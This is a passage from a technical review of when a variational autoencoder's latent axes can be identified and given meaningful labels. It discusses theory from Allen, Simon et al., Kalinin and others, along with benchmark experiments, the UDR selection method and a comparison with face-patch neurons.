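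If we restrict the posterior to diagonal matrices and repeat the calculation from the linear case, the loss relative to a full posterior is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\prod_j P_{jj}}{\det P}, \qquad P = I - \frac{1}{\beta}H.$$

This is the earlier rotation penalty with a separate $P$ for each image. A rotation that removes the penalty for one image may increase it for another.

The likelihood also affects what counts as perpendicular. If the decoder treats pixels as yes-or-no outcomes, the formula weights each pixel according to its predicted probability. The columns then have to be perpendicular under these weights, but may not be perpendicular without them.

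Kumar and Poole tested the mechanism on MNIST by giving the posterior a block-diagonal covariance, which allows correlations within groups of axes but not between groups. $J^\top J$ developed the same block pattern, which is good evidence that the decoder adapts to whatever restriction the posterior has. The expansion is accurate when posteriors are narrow, as they are for small β, although the approximate and exact objectives agreed over a fairly wide range of β.

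They also prove a uniqueness result that doesn't assume a linear decoder. Take an optimal β-VAE and a transformation that mixes its axes but preserves the prior. The transformed model has a strictly worse objective if the transformation always turns an allowed posterior into one that isn't allowed, and the best posterior in the enlarged family is unique. So the mixed models in the impossibility theorem generally score worse on a standard VAE's training objective.

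This rules out transformed copies of an optimal model, but not a different decoder that fits the data slightly differently and reaches the same objective. It also gives no reason to think that the surviving axes match the true factors. Kumar and Poole acknowledge that VAEs' disentanglement scores still vary with the random starting weights. They suggest that training may stop short of the optimum, that the scores may change under harmless rescaling, or that the dataset may be too small.

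### An exact identity and two conditions

Allen replaces these approximations with an identity known from earlier work on Gaussian expectations. For a decoder with Gaussian pixels, the best Gaussian posterior for image $x$ has a covariance $S_x$ that satisfies

$$S_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^\top J - \sum_{l}\big(x_l - g_l(z)\big)H_l(z)\Big],$$

where $l$ runs over the pixels and $H_l$ is the matrix of second derivatives of pixel $l$ with respect to the code. If the left-hand side is diagonal, the average on the right must be too. Allen concludes that diagonal posteriors encourage the decoder's derivatives to become diagonal.

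The identity is exact when the posterior covariance can take any form. If the encoder can output only diagonal covariances, optimising them enforces only the diagonal entries of the equation. The off-diagonal entries vanish only if the decoder has adapted so that a full-covariance posterior would do no better. A linear decoder can always adapt this way by rotating, but a nonlinear one may not be able to do so for every image at once.

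Allen then defines disentanglement in terms of the surface that the decoder traces out in the space of images. Moving along one latent axis traces a curve on this surface, which he calls a seam when it follows one of the decoder's principal stretching directions. The model is disentangled if the probability density on the surface is a product of independent one-dimensional densities, one for each axis. He proves that a smooth decoder that never maps two codes to the same image has this property if and only if it meets two conditions at almost every code:

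- C1: the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular.
- C2: the length $s_j$ of column $j$ depends only on $z_j$.

The reason is a change of variables. The decoder spreads the prior's probability over the surface, so the density at $g(z)$ is $p(z)$ divided by the amount of stretching. When the columns are perpendicular, the stretching is the product of their lengths, and the density becomes

$$\prod_j \frac{p_j(z_j)}{s_j(z)}.$$

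Each factor depends on its own coordinate alone only if $s_j$ does, which is C2.

C1 and C2 together are very restrictive. When both hold, we can rescale each axis separately so that all the columns have length 1 everywhere. The rescaled decoder preserves every distance along the surface, so it can bend the latent space like a rolled sheet of paper but can't produce a surface curved like a sphere. Even dSprites seems to break C2. The same small shift changes more pixels in an image of a large shape than in one of a small shape, so the column length for position depends on size. Rescaling the two axes separately can't remove that dependence.

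Allen's identifiability theorem assumes the data come from a decoder that meets C1 and C2 under a standard Gaussian prior. If a VAE's decoder also meets both conditions and gives the same density on the same surface, its axes match the data's independent components up to order and sign. The proof resembles the one for linear ICA, with the seam directions as eigenvectors of the log-density's matrix of second derivatives. The theorem can hold under a Gaussian prior because it requires distinct eigenvalues. The decoder's different column lengths distinguish the axes even though the prior doesn't.

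This theorem assumes C1 and C2 for the learned decoder rather than deriving them from the diagonal posterior. A separate lemma shows that if $J^\top J$ and the sum over pixels in the identity are each diagonal at every code in a neighbourhood, then C1 holds there exactly and C2 holds to first order. Training only makes the difference between these two matrices diagonal on average over each posterior.

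### An average over the posterior

A small example shows how much the average can conceal. Let each data item be the position of a dot in the plane, and let the positions follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. One decoder takes the horizontal and vertical coordinates as its two latent axes. Another uses the distance $r$ from the centre and the angle $\theta$:

$$g(r, \theta) = (r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta).$$

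For this Gaussian, distance and angle are independent. We can therefore rescale each to follow $N(0,1)$, and the second decoder generates exactly the same data from the standard prior. Its Jacobian has the columns $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(-r\sin\theta, r\cos\theta)$, which are perpendicular everywhere, so C1 holds. Their lengths are 1 and $r$, so the length of the angle's column depends on the distance and C2 fails.

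In the identity for a dot at distance $r_0$ and angle 0, $J^\top J$ is diagonal at every code. The off-diagonal entry of the sum over pixels is $-r_0\sin\theta$, which is nonzero almost everywhere but changes sign at $\theta = 0$, so a posterior symmetric around the true angle averages it to zero. Rescaling the axes to fit the Gaussian prior leaves a remainder that is negligible when the posterior is narrow. A diagonal posterior therefore fits this decoder almost perfectly even though the decoder violates C2, so the mechanism that favours perpendicular columns has almost no influence here on whether C2 holds.

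Averaging over the posterior weakens C1 less. Suppose the overlap between two columns varies as a sine wave along an axis where the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging removes more than 99% of the wave if its wavelength is 0.2, but only 18% if its wavelength is 1. So columns that are perpendicular on average are close to perpendicular at the codes of the training images, unless the decoder's response changes very quickly.

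A label has to hold over a much greater distance. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a traversal from −3 to 3 is 60 standard deviations long, and parts of it may pass through regions that contain no training image's code. Allen argues that raising β helps by widening the posteriors, which then cover more of the space and overlap more. He also suggests that the many qualifications between the identity and his two conditions may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is inconsistent.

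But perpendicular columns at every point of a traversal would not be enough to label the axis either, as the dot shows. Increasing $r$ moves a dot on the right of the picture further right, and a dot at the top further up. Someone who tried only seed images with the dot on the right would label the axis "horizontal position". A VAE may well not learn this decoder, because its encoder would have to jump where the angle wraps around, but that would be due to the smoothness of neural networks and not to the diagonal posterior.

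### Do perpendicular columns identify the factors?

The two decoders for the dot generate the same data from independent factors, and both have perpendicular columns, so independence and perpendicular columns together don't determine the axes. Allen credits the general result to Buchholz and colleagues (2022), who proved that the factors are identifiable if the decoder is conformal, meaning it preserves all angles, but not if it only satisfies the weaker condition C1. Allen therefore adds C2, which excludes the decoder based on distance and angle.

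Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, add a different condition on pairs of decoders that have perpendicular columns and produce the same data. At each code, one decoder's column directions are a rotated version of the other's. They require that if this relative rotation stays constant to every order as each axis varies alone, it also stays constant when several axes vary together. They argue that a violation would be an effect that belongs to a group of factors but to none of them individually.

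They use this condition to prove that independent factors are identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each, provided at most one factor is Gaussian. They prove the same for dependent factors if their ranges are bounded and every combination of values can occur.

The core of the proof has five steps:

1. Rescale each model's factors so that they fill a cube.
2. The map from one cube to the other takes faces to faces and edges to edges.
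3. This forces the relative rotation to be a signed permutation on every edge, and to stay the same along it.
4. At a corner, the relative rotation is therefore constant along each axis separately. By the extra condition, all its derivatives vanish there.
5. The decoders are analytic, meaning that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere, so the relative rotation is the same signed permutation throughout.

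Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a field. If the ball can be anywhere on a rectangular field, all combinations of horizontal and vertical position occur, which favours those two axes. On a circular field, the same reasoning would favour distance and angle. The boundary of the data therefore provides information about which axes to choose that perpendicular columns do not.

A standard VAE gives no such boundary, because all its coordinates are Gaussian and unbounded. Replacing each coordinate with its percentile makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and the theory treats this as a harmless rescaling, but a linear decoder with equal column lengths can still rotate freely afterwards. The theory excludes this case by also requiring the decoder to remain well behaved at the extremes of the percentile scale. To meet this requirement, the decoder's response to each axis would have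 to fade in the tails at the same rate as the Gaussian density, and no linear decoder does that.

| | Allen | Simon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement beyond perpendicular columns | Each column's length depends only on its own axis | No purely joint variation between any two models; regular behaviour at the extremes |
| Factors covered | Independent, including Gaussian ones | Independent with at most one Gaussian, or dependent with bounded ranges and all combinations possible |
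| Standard Gaussian prior | Covered | Not covered |
| Proof that training a VAE produces the required decoder | None; only an argument from averages | None |

Allen's theorem is more relevant to labelling the axes of an ordinary VAE, because it allows the usual prior and places conditions on a single decoder that one could check. Simon and colleagues allow correlated factors, which is more realistic for photographs, but their condition concerns every pair of models in a class, so nobody can verify it by examining one trained network.

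The two papers also disagree about how firmly the diagonal posterior leads to perpendicular columns. Simon and colleagues say this link is formally proven, citing a 2022 paper by Reizinger and colleagues and an earlier version of Allen's. In the current version, Allen claims only that the link tends to hold on average, and argues that the 2022 proof contains errors. One step of that proof relies on the inequality $\big|\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\big| \leq \|a - b\|^2$, which fails for $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, where the left side is 7 and the right side is 1. The conclusion may still be correct for narrow posteriors, as the approximate arguments suggest.

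### Do trained VAEs meet the conditions?

Allen trained Gaussian VAEs with ten latent axes on dSprites, using either diagonal or full posteriors, and averaged the results over five runs. Both MIG and the diagonality of the derivative terms broadly increased with β when the posteriors were diagonal, but showed no clear trend when they were full. The increase in diagonality was more visible in $J^\top J$ than in the second-derivative term, which suggests that these VAEs come closer to C1 than to C2.

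He also tried lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training. This gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement, whereas a constant β of 0.001 gave sharp reconstructions but poor disentanglement. Apparently the axes can align while the posteriors are wide and stay aligned as the model learns finer detail.

On CelebA, the diagonal models had a clear divide between active and passive axes, and traversals changed recognisable properties such as lighting or the direction of the face. With full posteriors, the axes differed more gradually in how much they affected the image, and the changes along them were harder to name. Both kinds of model produced images of similar quality. Among the active axes of the diagonal models, $J^\top J$ again had a visible diagonal pattern. The second-derivative term had little structure, and Allen suspects that estimating it for photographs takes more samples.

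Simon and colleagues first studied normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with no diagonal posterior. Training pushes flows toward independent coordinates, as it does VAEs, yet flows don't normally disentangle the true factors. Across 720 models, adding a penalty on overlapping Jacobian columns greatly improved recovery of those factors. The researchers generated the data with decoders whose Jacobian columns were perpendicular, so the result confirms the theory in a case where its central assumption holds by construction.

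They then replaced the diagonal posterior in a β-VAE with a more flexible, flow-based one. Over ten runs, the DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 and from 0.23 to 0.06 on the same datasets. Together with the full-posterior results of Rolínek and colleagues, these results are strong evidence that the diagonal form is responsible for much of the disentanglement in VAEs. However, the comparison used disentanglement scores rather than Jacobians, so it can't show that the original β-VAE met either paper's conditions. The β-VAE's score on Shapes3D also varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

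Generative adversarial networks provide a different kind of evidence because they have a generator but no posterior. Allen points to studies in which penalizing overlapping Jacobian columns or mixed second derivatives made these networks' axes more interpretable. The decoder's structure therefore seems to matter however it arises. For a VAE whose axes someone wants to label, C2 is easier to check than the second-derivative term suggests. It is enough to compute the length of each Jacobian column at many codes and see whether it changes when only the other coordinates change.

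## When do the axes match factors that a person would name?

A diagonal posterior can determine a VAE's axes without giving them human meaning. For example, if head angle and hair length don't move the data in perpendicular directions, a linear VAE trained on them learns the same axes in every run, but each axis mixes the two factors. Labelling an axis therefore requires showing both that it is determined and that it matches something a person would recognise. The training objective affects this match only through pixels. It favours directions that change the image in perpendicular ways and by different amounts, but the factors a person would name don't have to meet either condition.

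There may also be more than one correct set of concepts. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) give the example of colour in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. A colour can be described by its hue and saturation or by its amounts of red, green and blue. MIG, DCI and similar scores compare the axes only with the description that the dataset's designers recorded. A VAE with an axis for redness would lose points on a dataset that records hue, even though "redness" would be a good label. A low score is thus weaker evidence against labels than it seems, but a high score still means that the axes match factors somebody has already named.

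### Why the standard benchmarks suit VAEs

Zietlow and colleagues propose that VAE-based methods disentangle dSprites and Shapes3D because the true factors of these datasets happen to line up with the directions that VAEs prefer. In Shapes3D, for example, changing the colour of the floor, the wall or the object affects only the pixels of that part. The three sets of pixels don't overlap, so the changes are perpendicular. The changes also differ in size because the three parts cover different areas. Duan and colleagues note that in dSprites, moving a shape typically changes more pixels than resizing it.

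Photographs of faces have less of this structure. Turning a head and lengthening the hair change many of the same pixels, so there is no obvious reason for the two changes to be perpendicular.

### Altering the images but keeping the factors

To test their explanation, Zietlow and colleagues changed how the images vary locally and left the factors alone. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a β-VAE several times on the original images, and keep the runs with the highest and the lowest MIG. One has a disentangled code and the other an entangled code.
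2. Freeze both encoders and continue to give them the original images, so that each image keeps both of its codes.
3. Train another network, $m$, that takes the true factors $w$ of an image and outputs a faint pattern to add to it. The altered image is $x' = x + \varepsilon\,m(w)$, where every entry of $m(w)$ lies between −1 and 1.
4. Train $m$ to make the altered images easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones. Meanwhile, two decoders learn to reconstruct the altered images as well as each code allows.
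5. Alter the whole dataset in this way and train new models on it from scratch.

On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. The same factors still generate every image, and a person would presumably describe the altered image in the same words as the original.

A small example shows why such a faint pattern can matter. Suppose a unit step in one factor moves the image by 1.5 in one direction of pixel space, and a unit step in another moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. Now add a pattern of strength $0.1\sin\big(20(w_1 + w_2)\big)$ in a third perpendicular direction. If both factors have variance 1, the pattern contributes about 0.15% of the total variance, so it would barely affect ordinary PCA. But the pattern changes quickly with the factors. Where it changes fastest, the columns of the Jacobian become $(1.5, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$,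 and the direction in factor space that changes the image most lies about 41° from the first factor. If a VAE's posteriors are narrow enough to resolve the pattern, training puts some pressure on its axes to rotate there.

Zietlow and colleagues compared four VAE-based methods. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize total correlation, and SlowVAE uses the order of images in a sequence. They also tested permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a nonlinear ICA method that uses time order but is not a VAE. Each model had as many latent axes as the dataset has factors. As a control, they added random pixel noise of the same maximum strength instead of the designed pattern. The table gives the average MIG over ten random seeds per setting.

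| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

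On Shapes3D, the designed pattern removed most of the β-VAE's score, while noise of the same strength did not lower it. Plain autoencoders scored 0.09 on the original dSprites and 0.06 on the original Shapes3D, so the β-VAE lost nearly all of its advantage over a model whose training does not favour aligned axes. PCL scored as well as before, so the altered images still contain enough information to recover the factors.

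The fall in SlowVAE's score is perhaps the most surprising, because its designers proved that its assumptions about time make the factors identifiable. Its MIG on Shapes3D dropped from 0.53 to 0.13. Zietlow and colleagues infer that SlowVAE relies more on the local structure of the images than on the assumptions in the proof.

The control separates the effect of the designed pattern from that of noise less clearly on dSprites. Noise alone reduced the β-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.14, and it harmed FactorVAE more than the pattern did. The researchers explain that dSprites images vary so little that noise can hide weaker factors such as orientation. The separation is also less clear for the β-VAE on Shapes3D when measured by DCI. Its score fell from 0.73 to 0.43 with the pattern and to 0.56 with noise, so the fall from noise alone was more than half as large. For the other three VAEs, however,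 the pattern reduced DCI far more than noise did.

The researchers also varied each method's regularisation strength on Shapes3D, to check whether the score had fallen only because the old settings no longer suited the altered data. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of the score, but only once necessary axes began to become inactive. They discarded runs with fewer active axes than factors.

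This is convincing evidence that high scores on Shapes3D depend on a fortunate match between the dataset and the method. It is much weaker evidence about how common that match is elsewhere, because the network $m$ was trained with the true factors specifically to produce a pattern that favours the wrong axes, which no natural process does. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the helpful structure. A method's high score on Shapes3D therefore isn't enough reason to label the axes it finds in photographs.

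### Twelve thousand trained models

Even on the favourable benchmarks, a single run may fail to produce axes that match the factors. Besides proving their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with colours or textured backgrounds, Shapes3D, a set of car images and a set of toy images. All the models had ten latent axes and the same network architecture.

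The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over datasets and scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which determines the starting weights and everything else that differs between otherwise identical runs. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

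These percentages depend on the settings that the researchers compared. A wider range of regularisation strengths would probably have increased the share due to strength. All six methods used a diagonal Gaussian posterior, so the 37% measures the effect of choosing one penalty over another, and we can't determine from this experiment how much the diagonal posterior contributes.

Most of the methods try to make the latent axes statistically independent, and they succeeded for codes sampled from the posterior. But users normally take the posterior means as the code, and the means became more correlated as regularisation increased, except in one method that penalises such correlations directly. Sampling noise can hide this correlation. For example, if the means on two axes have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and independent noise adds variance 0.9 to each axis, the sampled codes have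 a correlation of only 0.09. Someone who labels both axes by their means could then be giving two names to nearly the same quantity.

Locatello and colleagues also looked for ways to pick good runs without labels. They compared disentanglement scores with the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation, and found no consistent pattern. This is roughly what one would expect from the linear theory, because the last few degrees of rotation change the ELBO very little.

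They then tested whether good settings carry over from one dataset to another. They chose the method and regularisation strength that scored best in one case, trained with a different seed, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model.

| Where the chosen setting is tested | Share of trials in which it does at least as well |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
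| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

The last two rows apply to a dataset without labels, and their values are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even after choosing a good setting, a user doesn't know which of its 50 seeds worked.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion about choosing runs. They add that disentanglement scores can differ systematically, partly because the scores are based on different definitions of disentanglement and partly because they use different ways of estimating the relation between axes and factors.

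### Selecting runs whose axes recur

Duan and colleagues proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a way to choose runs without labels. UDR compares several models, on the assumption that disentangled models resemble one another while entangled models differ from one another. The scores that Locatello's group had tried are computed from one model at a time.

They base the first half of the assumption on work by Rolínek and colleagues, from which they infer that successful runs on the same data differ only by a signed permutation. For the second half, they cite experiments in which neural networks with different seeds learned different internal representations, but they concede that this half has little theory behind it.

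UDR works in four steps:

1. Train many models, with several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. For each pair, compute a table $R$ whose entry $R_{ab}$ measures how closely axis $a$ of one model tracks axis $b$ of the other across the dataset, ignoring sign. The measure is either a rank correlation or a coefficient from a regression that favours few predictors.
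4. Turn each table into a score, and give each model the median of its scores.

The score for a pair is

$$\frac{1}{d_1 + d_2}\left[\sum_b \frac{\big(\max_a R_{ab}\big)^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{\big(\max_b R_{ab}\big)^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where the outer sums cover only informative axes, defined as those whose posterior differs from the prior by a KL divergence of more than 0.01. The numbers of informative axes in the two models are $d_1$ and $d_2$. An axis contributes 1 if it matches exactly one axis of the other model and has no similarity to the rest.

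For two models with two informative axes each, the score is 1 if their axes agree up to order and sign. If one code is rotated by 45° relative to the other, every correlation is about 0.71 and the score falls to about 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models from the same six methods, including 3,600 with known factors from Locatello's experiment. The average rank correlation between UDR and four scores that use the true factors was 0.54, rising to 0.60 when they compared models across all settings instead of only within one. The four scores correlated with one another only slightly better, at 0.67 on average.

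With a rank correlation of 0.54, UDR still makes many errors in ranking models. If the scores followed a joint Gaussian distribution, UDR would order two random models the same way as one of the supervised scores about 69% of the time. Two supervised scores would agree about 74% of the time, and guessing would match either one 50% of the time. Reducing the number of comparisons per model from 45 to five lowered UDR's correlation with the score of Higgins and colleagues only from 0.61 to 0.51 in one test.

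The researchers argue that UDR is sometimes a better measure than the supervised scores. In one example, a supervised score rated a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE about equally, at 0.774 and 0.751, but UDR scored the β-VAE higher, at 0.607 to 0.444. The β-VAE's traversals also looked cleaner to the researchers, though they were judging their own method. UDR rankings also predicted performance on later tasks. Their correlation with the fairness of classifiers built on the codes was 0.8, compared with an average of 0.72 for the supervised scores.

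The most important limitation for choosing a single run is what Duan and colleagues call the herd effect. A model's score depends on the models it is compared with. One disentangled run among 49 entangled ones would match none of them and get a low score, so UDR is better at finding good settings than at finding an exceptional run.

UDR also doesn't penalize a model for missing factors. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) trained a population of β-TCVAEs and repeatedly replaced the settings with low UDR scores, which produced models that agreed with one another very well. One result had a UDR score of 0.899 but a MIG of only 0.198, because the models had separated only the factors with the largest effect on the pixels. Further training did not separate the remaining factors.

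Estermann and colleagues learned the factors in stages. They used the learned axes to select images on which the factors already found hardly varied, trained new models on those images, and repeated the process. They then used the collected codes as substitute labels to train one model on the full dataset. They report better scores than earlier unsupervised methods on dSprites and Shapes3D, close to those of a version trained with the true labels.

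Missing factors are a relatively mild problem for labelling. If a model has clean axes for position and none for orientation, the position labels can still be correct. It is much worse if the runs agree on axes that mix factors.

### Can runs agree on the wrong axes?

UDR measures whether axes recur across training runs. Recurrence is evidence that the data and the training method determine the axes, but it is evidence that they match factors a person would name only if entangled axes don't recur. In the linear VAE with non-perpendicular factors, entangled axes do recur in every well-trained run, so their UDR score would be near 1.

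Duan and colleagues partly allow for this by restricting their claim to "non-adversarial" datasets. The images altered by Zietlow's group are adversarial in this sense, since the added pattern pushes every run towards the same entangled axes. Neither group measured UDR on these images. High scores would show that even standard nonlinear VAEs can learn the same axes in run after run without disentangling the factors.

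There is already a hint of this on unaltered data. Zietlow and colleagues found that four of the most entangled β-VAEs trained on the original Shapes3D all mixed wall colour with scene orientation in much the same way. This contradicts the idea that each model is entangled in its own way. UDR might still give such runs low scores if their axes are rotated relative to one another, but the researchers did not report their UDR scores.

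The correlations that support UDR also come from dSprites and Shapes3D, where the favoured axes tend to match the recorded factors. On these datasets, a method that only detects recurring axes will seem to detect meaningful ones. Duan and colleagues also applied UDR to photographs and report that it worked well, but they had to rely on traversals because the photographs had no recorded factors.

UDR is therefore useful for ruling out labels. If an axis doesn't reappear when the same model is retrained, its label describes only that network, not a stable feature of the data. Someone still has to check what a reappearing axis means.

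### Classes that share an axis with another factor

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, identifies another way axes can be aligned without being meaningful. He starts with a simplified dataset of one image per class and assumes the best possible decoder. Each class then occupies its own region of the latent space. At the boundary between two regions, which he calls a wall, the posteriors overlap and the decoder outputs a blend of the two images.

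A diagonal posterior gives these walls a preferred orientation. In two dimensions, Kalinin calculates that the penalty for a wall at 45° to the axes is up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ nats larger than for one perpendicular to an axis when the classes are far apart, but only about 0.001 nats larger when they are close to merging. With $d$ axes, the largest difference approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln d$, or about 1.15 nats for ten axes. So the diagonal posterior favours aligned axes for discrete classes as well as for continuous factors.

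An aligned axis can carry both a class and a continuous factor. If the images show squares and ellipses of different sizes, for example, one latent axis could run through the squares from small to large and then through the ellipses from small to large. This can give a lower loss than using a separate axis for shape, because each active axis adds to the KL penalty. Kalinin finds a case with three classes and one continuous factor in which sharing an axis gives a lower loss than using separate axes, even though the model has enough axes to keep the factors separate.

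The shared axis has no accurate one-word label. A short traversal starting from a medium square would show only a change in size, so a person might reasonably call the axis "size". A longer traversal would pass through a blend of a large square and a small ellipse before reaching the ellipses. Checking that the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular would not reveal the problem, since both factors use the same column. MIG could also fail to detect it, but the disentanglement part of DCI would detect it.

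If there are too few axes, some factors must share one. According to Kalinin, if $m$ continuous factors vary at a place where $s$ classes meet, keeping them all separate requires at least $m + s - 1$ axes. dSprites has four continuous factors and three shapes, so it would need six axes if all three shapes met at one place. Five would be enough only if the shapes were arranged in a row so that no more than two met. These counts treat orientation as if it needed only one axis.

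When two continuous factors have to share one axis, the best code in Kalinin's model can fold back and forth. One factor varies along each strand and the other changes from strand to strand, so a label for one factor would apply to only one strand at a time. The preferred number of strands is about $\sqrt{2A}$, where $A$, the strength of the added factor, is its image variance divided by $2\beta\tau^2$, and $\tau^2$ is the decoder's pixel variance. Numerical optimisation gave 3, 4 and 6 strands for strengths of 4, 8 and 16, close to the formula's 2.8, 4 and 5.7.

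Trained networks usually didn't produce such tidy folds. When Kalinin trained VAEs with two axes on artificial data with three factors, they mostly dropped the third factor or mixed it with the others. He also cautions that the layouts of his simplified classes may not match those of real image datasets, where images within a class vary and training may stop at a worse solution. The calculations show that alignment doesn't guarantee separate factors, but they don't show how often a VAE trained on photographs puts two factors on one axis.

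### Orientation and other cyclic factors

Some factors don't fit on a single axis however well training goes. An object that turns through 360° returns to where it started, but an axis doesn't loop back on itself. Suppose an encoder continuously assigned one number $f(\theta)$ to every orientation $\theta$. The difference $f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$ changes sign when $\theta$ increases by 180°, so it must be zero somewhere, and two opposite orientations would have the same code there. To avoid this, the encoder has to jump somewhere, giving two almost identical images very different codes.

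With two axes, a VAE can arrange the orientations in a ring instead. In Kalinin's idealised solution, the ring's radius approaches $\sqrt{2}$ as the posteriors narrow, and the two coordinates are $\sqrt{2}\cos\theta$ and $\sqrt{2}\sin\theta$. Both have variance 1, as the prior requires. Neither coordinate is the orientation, and rotating the latent space only changes where on the ring the angle is zero.

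The ring also can't satisfy the condition of perpendicular columns everywhere, because no fixed pair of axes lines up with it all the way round. The image changes only along the ring, which runs parallel to the second axis at some codes and to the first at others. Halfway between these codes, a step along either axis turns the object.

Traversals of such a code can be misleading. If the second coordinate is 0, moving the first from −3 to 3 shows the object in one orientation, then a blur, then the object turned by 180°. The blur appears because the centre of the ring decodes to an average over all orientations. If the second coordinate is 1 instead, the same traversal turns the object smoothly through about 143°. Someone who saw only the second traversal would label the first axis "orientation", although the other axis encodes orientation just as much.

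Kalinin observed rings in VAEs with two latent axes trained on rotated handwritten digits. For the digits 0, 1 and 8, an image's code went round the ring twice as the image turned once, in 97% to 100% of the tests. These digits look nearly the same upside down, so images 180° apart received almost the same code, with average distances of 0.17 to 0.67 between the codes. For images 90° apart, the distance between codes was 2.7 to 2.8, close to the ring's theoretical diameter of $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. The tests used images from the training set, so they don't show whether new images would behave the same way.

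A digit's symmetry did not fully determine its code. When one VAE learned the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 together, the code for the 3 also went round twice, although a 3 looks different upside down. The four digits formed rings around roughly the same centre, with radii from 0.40 for the 0 to 2.24 for the 1. Distance from the centre therefore indicated the digit and angle indicated its orientation, so each latent axis mixed the two factors.

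The entangled Shapes3D models of Zietlow and colleagues had a similar structure, with wall colour as the angle and the orientation of the scene as the distance from the centre. Hue is cyclic, running from red through green and blue back to red. These models had as many axes as factors, so a ring for hue used up an axis that another factor needed. The disentangled runs instead cut the ring and laid the hues out along one axis. The cut does little harm in Shapes3D because the dataset has only ten wall hues, and no image falls between the two on either side of the cut. The cut would be harder to learn in a dataset with continuously varying colours.

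Cyclic factors can also lower the scores. In a perfect ring code for dSprites, both coordinates are equally informative about orientation, so the gap in MIG for that factor is zero. Even if the other four factors were perfectly separated, MIG could not exceed 0.8. UDR assumes that each factor increases or decreases steadily along an axis, so two runs with equally good rings could get a low score only because the rings start at different angles.

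A label for a ring applies to the plane of its two axes. "Orientation, on axes 3 and 5 together" remains correct if those axes rotate into each other, but a label on either axis alone would not. Alternatively, one can build the cycle into the model with a circular latent variable and a decoder whose output repeats after a full turn. Kalinin points out that such a variable still has to match the object's symmetry. Images of a square repeat every 90°, so an encoder given only the image cannot recover the full angle.

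## What have attempts to label latent axes found?

Some researchers have looked for firmer evidence than traversals provide by comparing the axes with single neurons in monkeys or measuring how strongly each axis affects the decoded image. The comparison with neurons is the best evidence so far that a VAE's axes can be special in a way that rotated axes would not be, but it is weaker evidence for the names people give those axes.

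### Latent axes and single neurons

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared the latent axes of β-VAEs with neurons in area AM, a patch of the macaque brain that responds mainly to faces. It reused recordings of 159 neurons from two monkeys that had viewed 2,100 greyscale photographs of faces. Each photograph appeared three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time, and a neuron's response was the number of spikes it fired shortly afterwards.

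They then trained 400 β-VAEs, each with 50 latent axes, on mirror images of the faces, using ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β. For the main comparison they kept 51 models with high UDR scores, meaning that their axes reappeared under other seeds.

To match axes to neurons, they predicted each neuron's response from all the axes with a lasso regression, a linear fit that pushes as many weights as possible to zero. Their alignment score is high if each neuron depends mainly on one axis. In the preprint of the study, Higgins, Chang and colleagues, in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, explain that this is the completeness score from DCI, with neurons in place of generative factors. If $p_{dj}$ is the share of neuron $j$'s total weight that falls on axis $d$, and $D$ is the number of axes, the score is

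$$C = \sum_j \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_{d} p_{dj}\log_D p_{dj}\Big),$$

where $\rho_j$ is neuron $j$'s share of the weights of all neurons. The expression in brackets is 1 if a single axis predicts the neuron and 0 if all axes predict it equally. Several neurons may share an axis without lowering the score.

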